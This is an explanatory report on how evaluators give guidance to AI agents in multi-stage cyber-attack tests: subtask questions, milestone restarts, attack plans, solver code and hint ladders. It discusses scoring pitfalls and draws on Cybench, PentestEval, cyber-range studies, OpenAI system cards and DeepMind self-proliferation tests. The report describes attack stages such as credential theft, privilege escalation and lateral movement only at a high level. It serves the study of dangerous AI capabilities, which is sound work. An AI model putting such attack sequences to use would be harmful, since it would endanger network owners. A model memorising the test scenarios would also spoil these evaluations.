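# Kinds of guidance given to AI agents in multi-stage cyber tasks

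## What counts as guidance, and what an unguided run already gives

In tests of AI agents on cyber attack tasks, guidance is any information, state or code that an evaluator gives the agent beyond the goal and access in the task's unguided version. AI companies, government institutes and universities run these tests in closed environments to learn how much of an attack an agent could carry out without expert help. They add guidance mostly because agents fail early. If an agent gets stuck on the third of ten steps, the run doesn't test the last seven, and helping the agent past the third step is one way to test them.

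In this setting, an AI agent is a language model that acts through software. The model writes a command, a program runs it on a computer, and the output goes into the model's next prompt. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or runs out of turns. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists three additions that turn a model into an agent: tools it can call, feedback from the environment, and memory that lasts from turn to turn. (Penetration testing means attacking a system, with authorisation, to find its weaknesses.) The software that supplies these additions is called the scaffold, and its design affects the score. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 security puzzles, used a scaffold whose memory held only the opening prompt and the last three exchanges, so the model would lose a password found five turns earlier unless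 it had copied it into its running notes.

The Cybench puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which a player solves by recovering a secret string, the flag. A CTF typically tests one skill on one target. A cyber range is an isolated network of machines built for practising or testing attacks and defences. An attack on a range usually has many stages. For example, an attacker might get onto a first machine, gain higher privileges there, find credentials, and use them to reach the next machine, continuing until they reach the goal.

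### Pass/fail scores on a long attack

Suppose two agents always fail step 3 of a ten-step attack, and both score zero. If they instead started at step 4 with the earlier steps already done, one would easily finish the attack and the other would make no progress. This difference matters a lot for judging risk, because a better tool or a human accomplice that got past step 3 would let the first agent complete the attack but would do little for the second.

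Scores above zero are ambiguous too. An agent that completes each of ten steps 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole attack about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). An agent that always completes nine of the steps and completes the remaining step 11% of the time has the same overall score. Only the second agent has a bottleneck, a step at which most of its runs stop, so the two agents need different follow-up tests.

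In practice, agents may stop before the late stages of an attack, which leaves their performance on those stages unmeasured. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council tested six models on two attack scenarios in a cyber range. No agent reached the last three steps of the ten-step scenario, so the study has no data on how agents perform steps 8 to 10. This is close to the most favourable result the researchers could have reported, because an expert had already broken the attack into ordered steps for these runs and the researchers kept only each model's best run.

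Most published evaluations offer less detail than that. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed 18 prototype attack systems and found that all had a reported success-or-failure rate, while six also had their intermediate steps tracked. In a survey of 81 papers up to June 2026, He and colleagues found that pass/fail measures still dominate the benchmarks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on attack scenarios, describes a difficulty scale in *Introducing SOLVE+* that scores every step of a scenario separately, so an evaluator can see where a run fails and which skill that step needed.

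### The parts of the work that guidance can remove

To say what a piece of guidance does, one needs a list of the jobs that the agent would otherwise have to do itself. Studies of failed runs are a good place to get one. Lohrasbi and colleagues sort the causes of stalled runs into planning, execution, tracking of state, recovery and validation, plus faults in the environment. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, read the logs of 200 failed attempts by five systems and coded each by cause. Combining the two schemes, and splitting planning into its components, gives seven parts:

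- Choosing the target. Most machines on a realistic network lead nowhere. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, built eight ranges in which 113 of the 156 machines are decoys.
- Ordering the steps, which means seeing what depends on what. An agent that tries to log in to a server before it holds a valid credential for that server has the order wrong.
- Knowing the relevant weakness: that this service has that flaw, or at least which kind of flaw to look for.
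- Executing, or turning a correct idea into commands that run. Missing tools and wrong syntax account for 26% of the failures that Deng and colleagues coded.
- Keeping track of state, such as which machines and accounts the agent already controls. In 18% of the coded failures the agent lost something it had found earlier.
- Recovering from errors. Lohrasbi and colleagues set a strict standard here: an agent that switches tools or rewrites a command while keeping the assumption that failed has only repeated itself.
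- Recognising when a step is done. Some agents in the same study launched a program on a remote machine and took the launch as proof that the program had connected back to them.

These parts interact, so a test that removes one of them does not necessarily isolate the rest. Lohrasbi and colleagues asked five language models to judge what had limited each agent's best run, and compared four agents across conditions. In the first scenario, the main limit was mostly execution when the agents had the expert's ordered steps. When they had to draw up their own steps, at least four of the five judges named planning as the main limit for every agent, as one would expect. The second scenario nearly reversed this pattern. Planning and recovery were the main limits with the expert's steps, and execution was the main limit without them. These are a few selected runs, and no human checked the judgments,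 so they cannot settle how an ordered list of steps affects an agent. They are still evidence against assuming that an agent with a plan is limited only by execution.

### Four forms of guidance

A subtask question is about one step of the solution and has a checkable answer. The agent has to deal with it before attempting the next step. One example from Cybench is "Which file contains the account credentials?" The agent learns what to look for but still has to find it.

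A milestone is a checkable intermediate result, such as holding a particular credential. A milestone restart is a fresh run from a prepared state in which the earlier milestones are already complete. The agent skips the early work but gets no advice about the rest.

An attack plan, given at the start of the run, briefly outlines which components matter and in what order to deal with them. Some tests on OpenAI's cyber range included one. Evaluators sometimes go further and supply part of a working solution script, called solver code, which removes execution work as well as planning.

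A hint ladder is a fixed series of hints, each more specific than the last, like the prompt levels in AgentCyberRange. The evaluator can release the hints one at a time during a run or treat each level as a separate test condition.

### Milestone scoring is measurement

Milestone scoring is not guidance, because the evaluator records which milestones a run reached without telling the agent anything. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) defined eleven milestones over the course of an attack and compared each run by hand with the known solution to judge which ones the system had reached. This scoring did not affect how the systems behaved.

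Subtask questions fail that test, even when their purpose is to give partial credit. Happe and Cito classify the Cybench questions as implicit guidance, since an agent that has just answered a question about a credentials file has learned that the file matters. The fraction of subtasks solved in that mode is therefore a score under guidance and does not show how far the agent would have got alone.

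Measuring an agent's progress can easily become a way of helping it. In the system that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied, a second instance of the same model checks each step against a success criterion and sends its verdict back into the loop. Where a human expert wrote the criteria, this feedback gives the agent some human help in recognising when a step is done. Applying the same criteria to the logs after the run would have measured progress without helping the agent. Liu and colleagues give a smaller hint through the marker files they use to detect a compromised machine. The agent has to write the file itself, so the prompt has to name its location. One of the locations is writable only by an administrator, from which the agent learns that administrator access is worth pursuing.

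Human operators can also leak information. Some of the systems in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* needed a human operator, and the researchers restricted the operators to choosing default options, running the commands they received and reporting the results. An operator who also mentioned which result looked promising would have given guidance.

Milestone scoring can also introduce errors, but these affect the measurement, not the agent's behaviour. Happe and Cito warn that if a milestone is defined by a specific command, the scorer may fail to credit an agent that did the same thing with a newer, renamed version of the tool. They recommend defining each intermediate step by its result.

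### "Unguided" is a choice

In an unguided run, the agent gets only the task's standard goal, starting access and tools. Evaluators decide what is standard, and their choices differ.

*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) uses terms from human penetration testing to sort tests by how much the tester knows in advance. A white-box tester has the source code and architecture documents, a grey-box tester has partial knowledge, and a black-box tester knows nothing of the system's internal logic or layout. AI agent evaluations labelled "unguided" can fall anywhere on this scale.

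The unguided prompt for MOTP, a Cybench task, gives the agent the server's address and a copy of the files running on it, with only the real flag replaced by a dummy. A human tester would call this white-box work, because the agent can find the flaw by reading the code instead of probing from outside. The no-hint prompt for attacks on AgentCyberRange's ranges withholds the source code but supplies the entry addresses, usage notes for several tools, and a five-point routine that includes working inward from each compromised machine and not spreading effort equally over entry points that may be decoys. The prompt therefore gives some help with choosing the target and ordering the steps, even though its hint section is empty.

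Starting access varies just as much. Even in the mode that Lohrasbi and colleagues call fully autonomous, one scenario begins with administrator access to a jump server (a machine through which staff reach the rest of a network), so the test doesn't include breaking in. Giving the agent a login key to the first machine has the same effect. Such a start is acceptable, since security practitioners commonly run "assumed breach" exercises, in which the attacker is already inside, as Happe and Cito point out. But a success rate from that starting point covers less of the attack than one from outside the network.

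These extras can help an agent a lot. Irregular rates a task's scope of reconnaissance from 0 to 10, and a task that supplies the exact address, port and service to attack scores 0. Tool instructions can also help, though many evaluators would count them as part of the environment. When Deng and colleagues gave one existing agent the tool documentation and usage instructions it had lacked, its completion rate on 104 web security tasks rose from 27% to 38%. The gain would probably be smaller for a recent model, since the researchers say newer models already know the common tools much better.

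Two agents that both score 20% unguided may therefore have done quite different amounts of the work. The same item can also be guidance in one test and standard equipment in another. For example, every agent in MOTP gets the source files, which would be a large hint in AgentCyberRange.

### Attempts, budgets and confounds

Language models behave differently from one run to the next, so an agent that fails a task may solve it on a second try. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 - p)^k, and

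pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.

With p = 0.2 and k = 3, this comes to 1 - 0.512, or 0.488. Allowing three attempts makes an agent that solves a task one time in five look like one that solves it about half the time, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and putting an average over many tasks into it gives too high a figure. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times on 110 web vulnerabilities. It exploited 16.1% of them in an average attempt, and 28.2% if success in any of the three attempts counts. The formula with p = 0.161 would predict about 41%, because it assumes the same chance of success for every vulnerability. In fact they differ in difficulty, and 79 of the 110 were not exploited in any attempt. The 16.1% figure is labelled "Pass@3 (Avg.)", although it is a single-attempt rate averaged over three runs. Only "Pass@3 (Max)", the 28.2% figure,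 estimates pass@3 as the formula defines it.

A budget is the limit on the steps, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or time that a run may use. Step limits in the studies that Happe and Cito reviewed ranged from 15 to 60, where reported. Liu and colleagues allow 500 steps for an attack on a range and stop every run after two hours. One of their models, GLM-5.1, averaged 111 minutes per run, so the time limit probably ended many of its runs before they reached 500 steps. A faster connection to the same model might have raised its score.

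A confound is a difference between two test conditions, other than the one under study, that could explain the difference in scores. Unequal budgets are a common confound. Zhang and colleagues allow an agent 15 turns on a task without subtask questions and 5 turns per question with them, or 25 turns for a task with five questions. If an agent solves such a task only in the guided condition, the reason may be the questions or the ten extra turns.

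## Restarting the agent from a later point in the attack

A milestone restart gets an agent past a stage it can't complete by doing that stage for it. A subtask question helps little when the agent lacks the skill for a step, because the agent still has to carry out the step itself. A restart doesn't depend on that skill, so it is the most direct way to test stages that agents never reach in full runs. However, the new run begins from a position the agent might never have reached on its own, or might have reached in much worse condition.

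### Building the starting states

The evaluator has to choose the milestones first. Irregular recommends splitting a scenario into steps that each centre on one skill, such as gathering information or finding a vulnerability. This works well with restarts because a low pass rate at such a step points to a particular weakness. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step operation based on the espionage group APT29, the two hardest steps score 3.4 and 3.0 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10. Irregular gives planning and orchestration a single score of 4.2 for the whole scenario, because the skill lies in coordinating the steps. Restarts don't test this skill, so an agent can pass every stage from a prepared start and still be unable to keep a plan going from the first stage to the last.

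A milestone should be a result that every successful route has to produce. In one run that Lohrasbi and colleagues studied, Claude Opus 4.5 gave up on extracting credentials from a machine, tried likely passwords across many accounts instead, and completed the attack. The milestone "holds a working administrator credential" would cover both routes, whereas restarting from "has extracted the credential" would test the agent from a point it did not need to reach.

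For each milestone, the evaluator then prepares the machines, the access the attacker would hold by then, and any files the attacker would have collected or left behind. Before using this state, the evaluator should check that the milestone holds and that a known solution works from there to the goal. The evaluator should also look for traces of whoever built the state, since a leftover command history could show the agent how an expert did the job. Login sessions often cause trouble because they can expire or drop when the evaluator restores a snapshot, and an agent may then fail because of a fault in the test.

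Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe two ways to get the starting state. It can come from a human-written "golden" solution to the earlier stages, or from a random draw among the model's own runs that passed them. The model's own runs give more realistic states, but if an earlier stage is very hard, there may be no successful runs to draw from.

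The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated version of the second option for agents that operate ordinary office software. When an attempt passes a milestone's check, the system saves a snapshot of the workspace with notes on completed work, useful findings and remaining goals. Later attempts start from that checkpoint. After the last milestone, a final check covers all the task's requirements, including those from earlier stages. The system is designed to produce training examples, but its final check is worth copying in cyber tests because an agent in stage five can easily break something set up in stage two.

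Each stage then needs many runs. Ten is not many, because an agent with a true pass rate of 25% on a stage will fail all ten about 6% of the time.

### What the new run knows about the earlier work

An agent that had reached stage four by itself would remember a rough map of the network, the passwords that didn't work, and some idea of why it was on this machine. When testers start an agent at stage four, they have to replace that memory with something, and their choice affects what the test measures.

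The option that tells the agent the least is to restore the machines to their state at that point and give it only the task's usual goal. The agent then has to discover what access it already has, and it may spend much of its budget repeating scans that a continuous run would already have finished. If an agent restarted at stage four fails, for example, the failure could mean that it can't do that stage or that it never worked out that it was there.

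A written summary of the machines under control, the credentials and the relevant findings avoids this. But whoever writes the summary decides which findings are relevant, and that judgment is often part of the task. In *PentestEval*, a benchmark of penetration testing by stages, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which an early exploit made the server return a fragment of source code that named a hidden page. Every system they examined in this scenario received the same fragment. Their own reference pipeline used it immediately, PentestGPT turned to it only after other attempts had failed, and PentestAgent never picked it out. Giving the systems a summary that said "hidden page found" instead of the raw server response would have erased this difference.

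The evaluator can also continue an earlier run from a chosen point by restoring the machines to their state at that point and putting the run's full history up to then, including commands and output, into the model's context. The agent then keeps what it had learned, along with its dead ends and false beliefs. This method requires a run that reached the chosen point, and the result depends on which run the evaluator picks, so it's better to replay several. If the history comes from a different model, the agent also inherits habits and assumptions that it might never have produced itself.

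### What a restart controls and what it adds

Restarts mainly address the problem that few runs reach the late stages. Adding more runs from the beginning may not help when no agent gets that far, as in the longer scenario of Lohrasbi and colleagues. Another response is to make each run very long. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses data from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that the UK's AI Security Institute built, with 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. Each agent had five independent runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and the software condensed older material so the model could continue. Agents were scored on these whole runs, which gives at most five observations of any late stage per agent, regardless of the budget.

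A restart also lets the evaluator control the agent's step budget and context. An agent that reaches stage four with 40 of its 500 steps left may fail because it runs out of steps or because its context is full of failed commands. With a restart, the evaluator can give it a fresh context and vary the budget. If, to use invented numbers, the agent passes stage four in 80% of restarts with 200 steps and in 30% of restarts with 40, then much of its difficulty with that stage in whole runs comes from arriving with too few steps. Replaying the agent's earlier history loses part of this control because it brings the failed commands back into the context.

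A drawback of prepared states is that they are cleaner than the ones agents produce. In the runs that Lohrasbi and colleagues analysed, agents sometimes moved on after a false success or with unverified identities. Depending on the setting, 72% to 100% of the language-model judges' verdicts named the component that checks each step, or the surrounding software, as contributing to the problems. A verified starting state contains none of these false successes. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* criticizes single-stage benchmarks on similar grounds, including one with 13 Linux environments in which the agent starts with an ordinary user account and only has to gain higher privileges. The survey calls such preset states "idealized assumptions" and points out that isolating a stage cuts off the information that earlier stages would have passed to it.

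Restarting the agent from a later point also reveals that its starting state is on the path to the goal. An agent that starts with one server and one password can infer that both matter. In a full run, it might have six passwords, five of them useless, and not know which to try. An evaluator can hide some of this information by adding the dead-end credentials and irrelevant machines that an agent would typically have found by that point.

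The clean state and the disclosure probably raise the pass rate, while lost memory lowers it, and evaluators can't predict the net effect. They can partly check it at the second stage, which plenty of runs from the beginning usually reach, by comparing those runs' pass rate there with the rate from restarts at the same point. If the two rates differ a lot, the restart figures for later stages are less reliable.

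### Multiplying the stage rates

Once every stage has a pass rate, it's tempting to multiply them to estimate how often a whole run would succeed. Take an invented attack with five stages:

| Stage | Pass rate | Runs starting the stage, out of 100 | Runs passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 90 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 72 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 36 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 32 | 29 |

The rates in the table multiply to 0.29. Stage three is the bottleneck, and if a better tool or a human helper always got the agent past it, the product would rise to roughly 0.58.

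Restarts become valuable when an attack rarely succeeds. One that succeeds 29% of the time can simply be run from start to finish. If each of the five stages had a pass rate of 0.2, a whole run would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. Most runs would end at the first stage, so 400 whole runs would involve only about 500 stage attempts and would have an 88% chance of producing no successes. The same 500 stage attempts, divided into 100 restarts per stage, would estimate the product of the five pass rates with a standard error of a little under half its value. That estimate is crude, but much more informative than 400 failed runs. Højmark and colleagues prove that, in general, the product varies less from sample to sample than the raw success rate does.

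Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) to test for rare and dangerous abilities. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DeepMind researchers ran agents ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone, on tasks that tested self-proliferation (whether an agent could, for instance, set up its own infrastructure). On one task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From those forty failures, the researchers calculated with 97.5% credibility that the chance of completing the task in one trial was less than 1 in 2,700.

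The same kind of calculation on forty failed whole runs would have given a bound of about 9%. The milestone bound is more than 200 times tighter, entirely because of the assumption that the stage rates can be multiplied.

### When the product is wrong

Suppose an agent chooses one of two approaches on its first turn and keeps to it. In half of its runs, the approach suits the attack, and the agent passes each of two stages with probability 0.9. In the other half, it passes each stage with probability 0.1. A restarted agent chooses its approach again, so the pass rate across restarts is 0.5 at each stage, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.25.

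Whole runs do much better than that. The success rate is 0.81 with the good approach and 0.01 with the bad one, for an average of 0.41. The restart figure for stage two is too low because the evaluator started half of the stage-two runs with the bad approach, while only 10% of the runs that pass stage one use it. The other 90% use the good approach, so the pass rate at stage two for runs that get there is 0.82. Multiplying that by the stage-one pass rate of 0.5 gives 0.41.

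Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a hidden common cause makes every attempt succeed or every attempt fail. If the favourable case has a 10% probability, each stage has a 10% success rate. Multiplying the rates for two stages gives 1%, but the agent completes both stages 10% of the time.

Whether a restart repeats this mistake depends on what the new run receives. If the evaluator replays full histories drawn at random from runs that passed stage one, 90% of them will contain the good approach, and the product will be correct. If the evaluator restores only the machines, the approach is lost because it existed only in the model's context.

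The product can also overestimate the end-to-end rate. In the five-stage example, suppose agents usually pass stage three in a way that locks an account they need later. Agents restarted from a clean state would still succeed at stage four at a rate of 0.9, but agents that get there by themselves might manage only 0.6. The end-to-end rate would then be 0.19 instead of 0.29.

So the product equals the end-to-end rate under these conditions:

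- Every successful run passes through all the milestones, in the same order.
- At each stage, the restarts begin from the same mix of situations in which whole runs arrive there. "Situation" includes the agent's memory and remaining budget as well as the machines. A single prepared state is enough only if nothing else about how a run arrived affects its later chances.
- The agent, its tools and the rules for passing a stage are the same in both kinds of run.

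Even then, measured rates carry sampling error, so the two figures will rarely match exactly.

Assuming a single route can make the estimates too low in practice. Højmark and colleagues took ten tasks, mostly from a benchmark for general AI assistants, and ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times from states drawn from the model's own successes. When a whole run counted as a success only if the agent had submitted the right value at every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside on seven, and the estimates were too low. Only the grading of the whole runs had changed, so the shortfall came from runs that reached the right answer without hitting every milestone. This happened even though the researchers had picked tasks with a strict sequence. The models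 were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo and the tasks did not involve attacks, but a network with several ways in seems likely to make the problem worse.

Most of the milestones in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* follow a typical order, but an attacker can seek higher privileges and move to other machines at the same time, and can find credentials at any point. Multiplying success rates along one fixed sequence would therefore leave out many successful attacks.

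Scores from separate tests are even less suitable for multiplying. Liu and colleagues test web exploitation and the later spread through a network as separate tracks, on which GPT-5.5 scored 16.1% and 31.7%. The product, about 5%, isn't a meaningful estimate because the tracks use different targets and the first score is a share of all the flaws, whereas a real attacker may need only one.

### Retries and kept progress

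The product describes a single pass through the attack. A real attacker can try again, and their chance of success depends heavily on how much progress they lose when they fail. In the invented five-stage attack, three independent attempts from the beginning succeed at least once 64% of the time. If the attacker instead keeps each completed stage and gets up to three tries at the next one, they succeed 87% of the time.

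Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how restarting affects the risk when the agent never succeeded in testing. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so long as success stays rare. If the agent keeps its progress, the risk over four milestones grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts multiplies it by about 16. They also reanalysed the forty failures from the Gemini test to find how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could have before they could no longer say with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. The answer is 185 if the agent starts over after each failure, according to a computer-assisted proof, and 10 if it keeps its progress.

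In a cyber range, it is often more realistic to assume that the agent keeps its progress after a failure. A stolen password usually still works after a failed login elsewhere, and the range that Lohrasbi and colleagues used has no active defender to revoke it. The reset model may be more realistic when a defender notices the failure and shuts the attacker out. Under both models, the calculation assumes that success rates in real use are no higher than those measured from prepared states, whatever has happened in the campaign so far. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the tests don't check it. An agent that learns from its failures would violate it.

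### Stage-level testing in PentestEval

Published cyber-range tests that restart an agent at each milestone seem rare. A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found none. PentestEval comes fairly close, but it passes data about the target and the attack from stage to stage and does not restore the machine's state.

Yang and colleagues split penetration testing into six stages. A fixed set of tools does the first, collecting information about the target, and language models do the other five. For the stage-level tests, each model receives the output that human experts produced for the stage before, so an early mistake can't spoil a later score. The last stage differs slightly: it uses 36 exploits with syntax errors, because repairing faulty exploits is the task. The benchmark has 346 tasks across 12 web-based scenarios, and nine models averaged as follows:

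| Stage | What the score measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Filtering them | Overlap with the experts' selection | 0.55 |
| Deciding what to attack next | Agreement with the experts' priorities | 0.25 |
| Writing the exploit | Share of exploits that achieve their effect | 0.26 |
| Revising a faulty exploit | Share repaired so that they run | 0.60 |

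The later stages are still hard when the inputs are correct. Even with the experts' list of weaknesses, the models were poor at deciding which to use next. When Yang and colleagues also gave them the purpose of the current step, such as logging in as an administrator, the average rose from 0.25 to 0.50.

Multiplying these scores does not estimate how often an agent completes the whole attack, because they are not pass rates. GPT-4o's scores on the first four stages multiply to about 0.02, or 2%, but a pipeline that ran GPT-4o through the stages in order, passing its output from each stage to the next, completed 31% of attacks. The pipeline can exceed the product because an agent can miss most of the experts' list and still find the one weakness it needs, and because the pipeline can revise an exploit that fails.

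The more informative experiment replaces the pipeline's early outputs with the experts' answers and measures the success of whole attacks. With the correct list of weaknesses, success rose from 0.31 to 0.50. Correct filtering brought it to 0.53, and correct decisions about what to attack next brought it to 0.67. Supplying those decisions is closer to providing an attack plan than to restarting the agent, because it gives the agent choices throughout the attack. The results suggest that errors in finding weaknesses and choosing among them both reduce the pipeline's success substantially, while filtering errors reduce it only a little.

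The exact sizes of the gains are less certain. Each rate comes from 36 runs, so 0.50 and 0.53 differ by a single run. The published counts also don't match the three higher rates. With the correct list of weaknesses, for example, the pipeline reportedly succeeded in all three runs on five scenarios and in one or two runs on five more. That is at least 20 successes out of 36, or 0.56. The same arithmetic gives at least 0.58 and 0.72 for the other two. The gains may therefore be somewhat larger than reported, but their order is the same either way.

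### Locating failures without intervening

Lohrasbi and colleagues look for bottlenecks by studying the records of completed runs without intervening in them, which avoids every artefact of a prepared state. For the runs in which an expert had supplied the steps, they compute a score for each model at each step. They measure how many standard deviations the model's token use, attempts and time each lie above the average for all models at that step, then add up the results, counting anything below average as zero. A model that used 1.5 standard deviations more tokens than average, 0.5 more attempts and less time than average would score 2.

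The score identifies steps where one model struggles more than its peers. A step that takes the same effort for every model scores zero, however hard it is. Steps that no model reached have no score, but restarting the agent from a later point in the attack can fill that gap.

The study relies on its five language-model judges to explain the stalls, and their agreement was moderate. At least four of the five chose the same main cause in 12 of the 23 runs by the four agents that the study compared most closely. Lohrasbi and colleagues present these causes as interpretations rather than causal claims, which seems right because they changed nothing in the runs.

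Restarts could test such interpretations. In one autonomous run, Claude Opus 4.5 collected credential material but never used it, and four of the five judges blamed a failure to recover and adapt. An evaluator could restore the machines to that point and restart the agent with its full history twenty times. If the agent used the credentials in most of those runs, the original stall was largely bad luck. If it kept stalling, the evaluator could restart it from the same machine state with a short factual summary in place of the history. Success would suggest that something in the full history had been holding the agent back, though the summary might also have pointed it to the credentials. Continued failure would make it more likely that the agent doesn't know how to use what it has found.

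## Giving the agent a plan of the whole attack

Unlike a milestone restart, an attack plan leaves the agent to carry out every step itself, but gives it a rough route at the start. If an agent that failed without the plan succeeds with it, finding the route was probably a large part of its problem. An agent that still fails is also being stopped by something else.

### OpenAI's three-condition test

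The best-documented test of this kind dates from April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) introduced a cyber range in the system card (the safety report a company publishes with a new model) for o3 and o4-mini. The range had two scenarios. One of them, "Online Retailer", imitates the network of a small web shop. It has a Linux machine where the attacker starts, a Windows machine, a build server (which developers use to assemble and release software), the web server that runs the shop, and a cloud storage area with sensitive data. The attacker is meant to move from the starting machine to the build server, which exposes a password for the shop's administration page, then take control of the web server and finally reach the cloud storage.

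"Simple Privilege Escalation" has only two Linux machines. The attacker finds a password on one, logs in to the other, and exploits a flaw there to gain administrator rights.

OpenAI didn't consider any single step in the retailer scenario new. It expected the difficulty to come from not knowing where the weaknesses are, from having to act against real software during a realistic intrusion, and from having to work out the order of the steps. It ran both scenarios in three conditions:

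- Unaided: the agent gets the goal and a login key, and nothing more.
- With a plan: the agent gets a rough plan of how to reach the goal. OpenAI labels this condition "With Hints".
- With solver code: the agent gets part of a program that solves the scenario.

Each condition had 30 runs in the retailer scenario and 16 in the smaller one. OpenAI scored the unaided and plan conditions by pass@12 and the solver-code condition by pass@1.

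None of the five models solved either scenario, unaided or with the plan. With solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both scenarios in a large share of runs. The older o1 and o3-mini could solve the smaller scenario with solver code but struggled with the retailer scenario.

The plan didn't improve final scores, but it helped some models reach more milestones. Without help, the models didn't get far into the retailer's network. With the plan, o3 and o4-mini got much further, but they couldn't get the web server to run the attacker's commands without solver code. In the smaller scenario, o4-mini reached every recorded milestone without help and failed only at exploiting the final flaw.

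OpenAI warns that its milestones are a rough measure. It looks for them in the record of each run, where a randomly generated password is easy to spot but control of a server is not. It left out some necessary milestones because they were too hard to detect. An agent can also reach a milestone by the wrong route. In July 2025, OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT agent, a model that could operate a browser and other tools. Without help, ChatGPT agent found the web server's username more often than other unaided models did, but OpenAI thinks it probably guessed the name without getting into the build server.

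### Planning and execution

The evidence partly supports the view that these models were limited by execution, able to follow a route but not to carry out its hardest step. A plan eases two of the three difficulties that OpenAI named, finding the weaknesses and ordering the steps, but giving the models one didn't produce a single success.

But the step where the models stopped requires both finding a usable flaw in the web server and exploiting it. In July, OpenAI described the models given the plan as unable to identify a way in, which sounds more like a failure to find the flaw. Solver code would normally help with both tasks, so the models' success with it doesn't show which one had stopped them. An evaluator could test this by adding a condition that names the flaw but provides no code.

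In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI describes a later experiment in which the agent has to analyse a modified program and then attack the server running it. Earlier models succeeded only when the evaluators gave them the specific memory addresses needed for the attack. Those addresses were the result of analysis that the models couldn't do themselves, rather than a plan or code.

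The results also don't show that the models could plan. They stopped early when unaided and got further with the plan, so they had trouble finding the route as well. OpenAI's conditions cover three of the four possible combinations:

| | Agent finds the route | Evaluator supplies the route |
|---|---|---|
| Agent carries out the steps | Unaided | With a plan |
| Evaluator supplies much of the execution | Not tested | With solver code |

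Without results for the fourth combination, we can't tell whether help with execution alone would have been enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent finds the route in 10% of runs and can carry out a known route in 2%. It would succeed in 0.2% of runs unaided, 2% with a plan, and 10% with execution handled for it. Execution is the larger problem in this example, but an agent with perfect execution would still fail in 90% of runs.

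In the same example, the plan makes success ten times as likely, but an evaluator could easily miss the improvement because thirty runs at a 2% success rate have a 55% chance of producing no successes. Milestone scoring is essential in a test like this because the final score may not change even when the plan helps a great deal.

### Twelve attempts against one

OpenAI's choice of metrics confounds the comparison, because it reports pass@12 for agents without solver code and pass@1 for agents with it. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a pass@12 of 46% and a pass@1 of 5%, so its reported score would fall from 46% to 5% when it received the code, even if the code made no difference.

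In OpenAI's April 2025 results, this bias worked against the solver-code condition, which had the stricter metric. That condition still came out far ahead, so it is safe to conclude that the code helped. A small difference would have been harder to interpret.

The same problem became more serious in August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reported pass@12 for unaided runs and pass@1 for runs with the plan. Suppose the plan doubles an agent's success rate from 5% to 10% per attempt. The reported scores would be 46% without the plan and 10% with it. An evaluator with 30 runs in each condition can avoid this problem by computing both metrics for both conditions, without extra runs.

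Pass@12 is also very sensitive to luck when it is estimated from 30 runs. The usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of 12 runs that contain at least one success. One success in 30 runs gives 40%, because a random set of 12 has a 12 in 30 chance of including the successful run, and two successes give 65%.

OpenAI's own results showed this sensitivity. ChatGPT agent solved Simple Privilege Escalation in none of 16 unaided runs in July and in one of 30 in August. OpenAI attributed the higher score to the larger number of runs, which is plausible, since an agent with a 1-in-30 success rate has a 58% chance of failing 16 times in a row. Even 30 failures in 30 runs would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a success rate of up to about 9.5% per attempt, which would give a pass@12 of about 70%.

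### What later system cards kept

OpenAI kept the three conditions for only a few months:

| System card | Unaided | With a plan | With solver code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | pass@12 | pass@12 | pass@1 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | pass@12 | pass@12 | pass@1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | pass@12 | pass@1 | Dropped |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | At least one success in 16 runs | None described | None described |
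| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | At least one success in 16 runs | None described | None described |

In August, OpenAI stopped giving agents solver code "due to the ease of the task". The range had five scenarios by then. gpt-5-thinking solved none of them unaided and two with the plan, though infrequently. A smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved Simple Privilege Escalation in two of its 30 unaided runs and consistently with the plan. With the plan, it was also the first model to solve Online Retailer. OpenAI thinks the smaller model probably did better because it typically worked longer on each attempt. If so, how much a plan helps depends partly on how persistently the agent works.

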